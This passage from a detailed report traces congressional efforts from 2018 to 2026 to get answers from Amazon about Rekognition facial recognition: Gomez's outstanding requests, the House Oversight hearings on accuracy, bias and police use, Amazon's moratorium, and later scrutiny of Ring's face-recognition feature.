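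However, Amazon's response to another inquiry that month followed the pattern Gomez had described. When a human rights organisation invited the company to comment on a shareholder resolution against sales to government, Amazon replied with a set of links, including one to an AWS blog post (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon's response re shareholder resolution*, 2019).

### Gomez's eleven outstanding requests

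Gomez kept asking through 2019 and provided the fullest record of what Amazon left unanswered. On 16 June 2020, days after Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, Gomez (2020) sent Bezos a list of eleven "outstanding requests" with the dates he had made them.

| Request | Dates given by Gomez |
|---|---|
| How Amazon makes customers obey its terms of use | 26 July 2018; 24 January and 27 February 2019 |
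| Internal accuracy and bias results by race, gender, skin pigmentation and age | 29 November 2018 |
| Why police can still use the 80% default | 6 February, 27 February and 26 September 2019 |
| Privacy protections for innocent people | 29 November 2018 |
| Automatic deletion of unused biometric data | 29 November 2018 |
| Audits of police use for secret surveillance | 6 and 27 February 2019 |
| Reported surveillance partnerships with over 1,350 police departments | 6 and 27 February 2019 |
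| Records on police and intelligence agencies that use Rekognition or have discussed it with Amazon | 6 February 2019 |
| Links to body cameras or public camera networks | 6 and 27 February 2019 |
| Whether the training photos skewed white | 6 and 27 February 2019 |
| Reported marketing to ICE | 6 and 27 February 2019 |

Some of these questions had been open longer than Gomez's dates suggest. He dated the requests about audits and body cameras to February 2019, but Markey had raised both in July 2018, and Gomez himself had signed a letter containing them that November. Ellison and Cleaver had asked for the names of police customers in May 2018. Gomez called his list "representative" and "non-exhaustive", so he may not have meant the dates to be complete.

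The list also needs some correction in Amazon's favour. Gomez gave the recommended threshold as 95%, nearly two years after Wood and Punke had put it at 99%. The 1,350 partnerships probably involved Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera business, rather than Rekognition. Amazon had also given at least partial public answers on three other points. It had said that it cut off customers who broke its rules, that the 80% default was meant for general uses, and that it had followed up with interested customers after the sessions where it discussed Rekognition. Gomez found these answers inadequate, but he was not claiming that Amazon had been silent.

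Some of the remaining requests were for information that a company might want to keep confidential, such as its customers' names or the contents of its training data. It is harder to see why Amazon would leave open for a year and a half the question of whether Rekognition had an automatic deletion mechanism, since a yes or no would have revealed nothing about any customer.

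## The House Oversight hearings of 2019 and what followed

Gomez, a Democrat, made many of those requests in early 2019, after his party had won control of the House in the November 2018 elections. In January, Elijah Cummings of Maryland became chairman of the House Oversight Committee. Its members included three of the people Rekognition had falsely matched: Gomez, DeSaulnier and Clay. They could now question witnesses under oath at hearings their own party had called, and the committee could subpoena a company that refused to cooperate.

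The committee, then under Republican control, had already examined police use of facial recognition in 2017. Cummings also had a personal reason to return to the subject. He had joined the crowds in Baltimore in 2015 after Freddie Gray's death at the hands of police, and later learned that officers had used facial recognition to find and arrest protesters. He scheduled two hearings, one on civil liberties for 22 May 2019 and one on government use for 4 June.

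### The hearing of 22 May 2019

Five witnesses testified on 22 May, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform. They were Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League; the law professor Andrew Ferguson; Clare Garvie, who studied police use of facial recognition at Georgetown University; Neema Singh Guliani of the ACLU; and Cedric Alexander, a former president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives. Nobody from Amazon testified, and nobody at the hearing mentioned inviting the company.

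Amazon was talking privately with members of the committee. DeSaulnier said he had argued "with Amazon yesterday" and urged the company to work with Congress on the technology's effects on society. He complained that technology companies were "not even coming halfway". Gomez said his office had held nine meetings with Amazon representatives since the ACLU's test and that his concerns "only grow day by day". Neither described what Amazon had told them. Private meetings benefit a company because its staff are not under oath and the public gets no transcript.

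Clay, who said he had "allegedly" been misidentified, asked Guliani what the test meant for the average American. She replied that the ACLU had used clear portraits, which she called ideal conditions, and that a person stopped by police would not have the information to show that the software was wrong. Clay then asked whether the ACLU had shared its methods and data. Guliani repeated that the ACLU had withheld the arrest photos for privacy. No one on the committee asked for the 28 similarity scores or the racial make-up of the database.

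Buolamwini told Clay that her own tests had also found problems with Amazon's software. It had made errors on more than 30% of darker-skinned women and on none of the lighter-skinned men. In another test it labelled Oprah Winfrey male.

These errors were in guessing gender, which is a separate task from matching faces, so the 30% figure is not a rate of false matches. It was still a valid reason for concern, because Amazon had sold software with a large disparity in guessing gender and had published no results by race or sex for matching faces.

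Buolamwini had made clear in her opening statement that she was describing gender guesses, but the distinction was lost later that morning. Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts said companies were pushing technology on police "despite knowing that it works only 30 percent of the time". She may have been thinking of Buolamwini's result. If so, she presented the error rate for one group as the success rate for everyone.

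Buolamwini and Guliani also cited British police trials with false-match rates of more than 90%, a figure that needed more explanation than it got. It was the share of the system's alerts that were wrong, not the share of passers-by it misidentified. When cameras scan a large crowd for a few wanted people, most alerts can be false even if the software errs on very few faces. The trials were still a serious problem for the people stopped, and Buolamwini put the number misidentified at more than 2,400.

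Garvie said that the Washington County sheriff's office, an Amazon customer, had described a case in which the software gave the person charged a score of 70% and someone else 90%. If she had the scores right, the office was using a threshold below Amazon's 80% default, because a 70% result would otherwise not have appeared. Officers may have had good reasons to prefer the lower-scoring person, but Garvie argued that prosecutors should have to tell the defence about the other candidate, since they have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence that could help the accused.

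### Outside testing and the case against a moratorium

Gomez focused on independent testing. He said that NIST tests algorithms that companies choose to submit, and that Amazon had not submitted Rekognition before February 2019, although police had been using it since 2017. He quoted a January blog post in which Amazon wrote that the software "can't be downloaded for testing outside of Amazon". Rekognition runs on Amazon's servers, so the company could not simply hand over the product it sold to customers. Buolamwini countered that Microsoft had found a way to let NIST test its system.

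Amazon had probably not submitted its software by June 2020, because Gomez was still asking then whether it planned to. His mention of February could suggest that Amazon had submitted it after that month.

Buolamwini agreed with Gomez that outside testing was essential, but she also wanted NIST to improve its own work. She said one of NIST's photo collections was 75% male and 80% lighter-skinned. A program could score well on such a collection while performing badly on darker-skinned women, because so few of the photos showed them.

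Buolamwini, Garvie and Guliani all called for a moratorium on police use. Ferguson wanted Congress to ban general surveillance of faces and to require a warrant for searches for a particular suspect, and he favoured a pause if Congress did neither. Alexander, who had spent 40 years in policing, was the only witness to argue against a full halt. He thought the technology could help keep communities safe, and he called San Francisco's recent ban on its use by city agencies an understandable overreaction.

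Alexander said software firms sold the technology to police without adequate training, and the police chief became "the bad guy" when something went wrong. He wanted standards for both the companies and the police, and wanted departments to tell the public how they used the software. Cummings objected that a product that misidentified people was defective, whatever its benefits. By the end Alexander had softened his opposition to a pause. He would still "rather not see a moratorium", he said, but one deserved consideration if the problems were as serious as the other witnesses believed. He asked Congress to find out first what benefits police would lose.

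### Agreement between the parties

The Republicans on the committee were as alarmed as the Democrats. Jim Jordan of Ohio, the senior Republican, called for a "time out". Mark Meadows of North Carolina told the Democrats that they had found the "sweet spot" where progressives and conservatives meet, and urged them to work on legislation together. Cummings expected the committee to produce a bill and said the main question was whether it should include an all-out moratorium.

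Jordan, though, was worried mainly about the government's use of facial recognition, rather than about Amazon. He asked how the FBI had gained access to state driver's licence photos without a vote by elected officials, and whether the tax authorities might use the technology against people for their political beliefs. Gomez and DeSaulnier wanted to know what Amazon was selling and how well it worked. A law restricting federal agencies could have satisfied Jordan without requiring Amazon to answer Gomez and DeSaulnier's questions.

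Amazon's shareholders voted on two proposals about facial recognition the same day. The first asked the board to stop selling the technology to governments unless it concluded, after an independent evaluation, that the technology did not contribute to human rights violations. The second asked for an independent study of the risks. Both failed, with about 2.4% of votes for the first and 27.5% for the second. Near the end of the hearing, Gomez announced that the first proposal had failed and said this made action by Congress more important.

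### Federal agencies on 4 June

Four government witnesses testified at the second hearing: Kimberly Del Greco of the FBI, Gretta Goodwin of the GAO, Charles Romine of NIST and Austin Gould of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers. Their testimony, published by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, was far more specific than anything Amazon had given Congress.

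Goodwin said the FBI could search, or ask others to search, more than 640 million photos. Most were passport and driver's licence photos rather than mug shots. In 2016 the GAO had made six recommendations about the privacy and accuracy of the FBI's searches, and five were still open. The FBI had not checked the accuracy of the state systems it relied on. Before introducing its own system, it had tested only searches that returned 50 candidates, and had not measured how often those candidates were wrong.

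Del Greco replied that the FBI had since tested shorter lists, and that the Justice Department disagreed with the GAO about which privacy notices the law required. But she could not say how many searches had led to arrests or convictions. The FBI had agreements with 21 states to search their photos, and an elected official had signed the agreement in only one, Illinois.

Gomez asked what confidence level the FBI used, mentioning Amazon's 80% default. Del Greco answered that the FBI did not set one, because its system never declared a match. It returned two to 50 candidates, and a trained examiner compared them with the photo. Returning several candidates avoids the false certainty of a single name, but every search then includes people who are not the suspect, and the result depends on the examiner. When Gomez asked whether the FBI taught its staff about bias in the algorithms, Del Greco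 said it did not.

Rashida Tlaib of Michigan also asked Del Greco at the hearing about reports that the FBI was using Rekognition. Guliani had testified in May that the bureau was reportedly piloting the software, and Garvie had said that the bureau had acquired it or was using it. Del Greco said that the FBI had no Rekognition pilot, had no contract with Amazon for the software, and was not using it. She added that she had checked before coming.

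Her denial carries some weight because it was under oath, but she spoke for only one division and qualified her statement about the contract with "to the best of my knowledge". Earlier that morning, Representative Jody Hice of Georgia had produced purchase records for FBI software that collected data from social media, and Del Greco had not known about it. Tlaib asked for documents to confirm the answer on Rekognition, and Del Greco promised to supply them.

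Romine reported that the best of the roughly 70 developers in NIST's tests reached about 99.7% accuracy, while the worst were some 60 times less accurate. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, asked what kind of error this measured. Romine was unsure at first but later described it as the rate of missed matches. The figure therefore did not measure false matches, the error that the committee's three misidentified members had complained about. NIST was still studying differences by race, sex and age, and could not make a company fix any it found.

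Gould defended airport trials in which the TSA used cameras to check passengers' identities. He said passengers could decline, but he knew of no specific appropriation for the trials. Meadows told him to stop them until he had established his legal authority.

Cummings planned to bring the witnesses back in about two months to report progress. Goodwin said the GAO was studying commercial uses of facial recognition, probably in response to the request Markey and his colleagues had made in July 2018.

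### The third hearing and the promised bill

Cummings died in October 2019. His successor, Carolyn Maloney of New York, held the third hearing on 15 January 2020, on the companies that develop and sell the technology. This was the most natural of the three hearings for Amazon to attend, but the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020) again lists no witness from the company. Romine returned, joined by two researchers on technology policy, a privacy specialist and a lobbyist for the security industry. Maloney and Jordan did not mention inviting Amazon in their opening statements, so it is unclear whether the company declined or the committee never asked.

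The members had better evidence by then. In December, NIST had published tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18 million photos. In database searches, most algorithms produced more false matches for women and African Americans, particularly African American women. Some of the most accurate algorithms had similar false match rates across these groups. The results supported the ACLU's general concern about race but also showed that a disparity was not inevitable. They could not establish whether Rekognition had such a disparity, because results varied so much from one company's algorithm to another's.

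Brenda Leong of the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum complained that the media often confused facial recognition with software that guesses gender or emotion. She said that such software carries significant risks of its own, and that effective regulation depends on understanding how each technology works.

Meadows worried that the committee was focusing too much on errors. He noted that the ACLU had used an 80% threshold, which he said was bound to produce many false matches, and predicted that companies would eliminate such mistakes within months. That was far too optimistic, since no threshold removes every error. His larger point was sound. He was less afraid of the software misidentifying Gomez than of the government misusing a correct identification.

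Maloney promised to introduce and vote on a bill "in the very near future". Jordan said Republicans had their own bill, which would make federal agencies disclose how they bought and used the technology. He added that he did not want to hamper private companies unnecessarily.

The committee's bipartisan bill does not seem to have been introduced. Two of its main Republican supporters left the committee's leadership in March 2020, when Meadows became White House chief of staff and Jordan became the top Republican on the Judiciary Committee. That June, Markey, Jayapal, Pressley and Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon proposed a separate bill to halt federal use of facial recognition and withhold some police funding from states and cities that did not adopt their own moratoriums. It did not pass. As of late 2026, Congress appears to have passed no law that specifically governs police use of facial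 recognition, although general constitutional and civil rights law still applies.

### Amazon's moratorium

On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. It said it supported federal regulation and was ready to help. For two years the company had opposed a ban and argued that a high confidence threshold and human review were sufficient safeguards.

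The announcement was 102 words long, and Gomez wrote to Bezos six days later to ask what it meant. He asked whether Amazon would stop selling Rekognition to police or only stop them from using it, and whether the pause covered existing contracts and federal agencies such as ICE. He also asked whether Amazon would keep developing the software during the pause, whether it would let NIST test it before sales resumed, and what would happen if the year-long pause ended without a federal law.

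These questions were practical because a sheriff's office and an immigration agency might both search for faces, but only the sheriff's office is plainly "police". Gomez welcomed the company's apparent change of direction but warned that corporate support for Black Lives Matter was too often "performative at best".

Congress passed no federal law on facial recognition within the year. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice, and does not seem to have announced an end to it since. The extension removed the expiry date that had troubled Gomez, but Amazon could still resume sales whenever it chose because the restriction was its own policy.

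### Facial recognition in Ring doorbells

Markey has since had a similar correspondence with Amazon about its Ring doorbells. In 2019 he asked whether the company planned to add facial recognition to them, and Amazon declined to answer, according to Markey (2025). In September 2025 Amazon announced "Familiar Faces", a feature that recognises people who regularly appear at a customer's door. On 31 October Markey wrote to ask Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, to abandon the feature and explain how passers-by could consent to having their faces scanned. Jassy replied on 21 November, the deadline. According to Markey (2026), Amazon confirmed that doorbell owners had to opt in but offered no equivalent choice to the people they filmed. Owners could keep face data indefinitely, and a visitor who wanted it deleted had to ask each owner separately. Amazon also reported that 2,723 law enforcement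 agencies used its Neighbors Public Safety Service, through which police can ask Ring owners for footage, up from 2,161 in 2022. These answers were more precise than those Markey received about Rekognition in 2018, but Amazon still launched the feature. On 11 February 2026, after a Super Bowl advertisement about using Ring cameras to find lost pets provoked a public backlash, Markey wrote again and asked Jassy to discontinue Familiar Faces.
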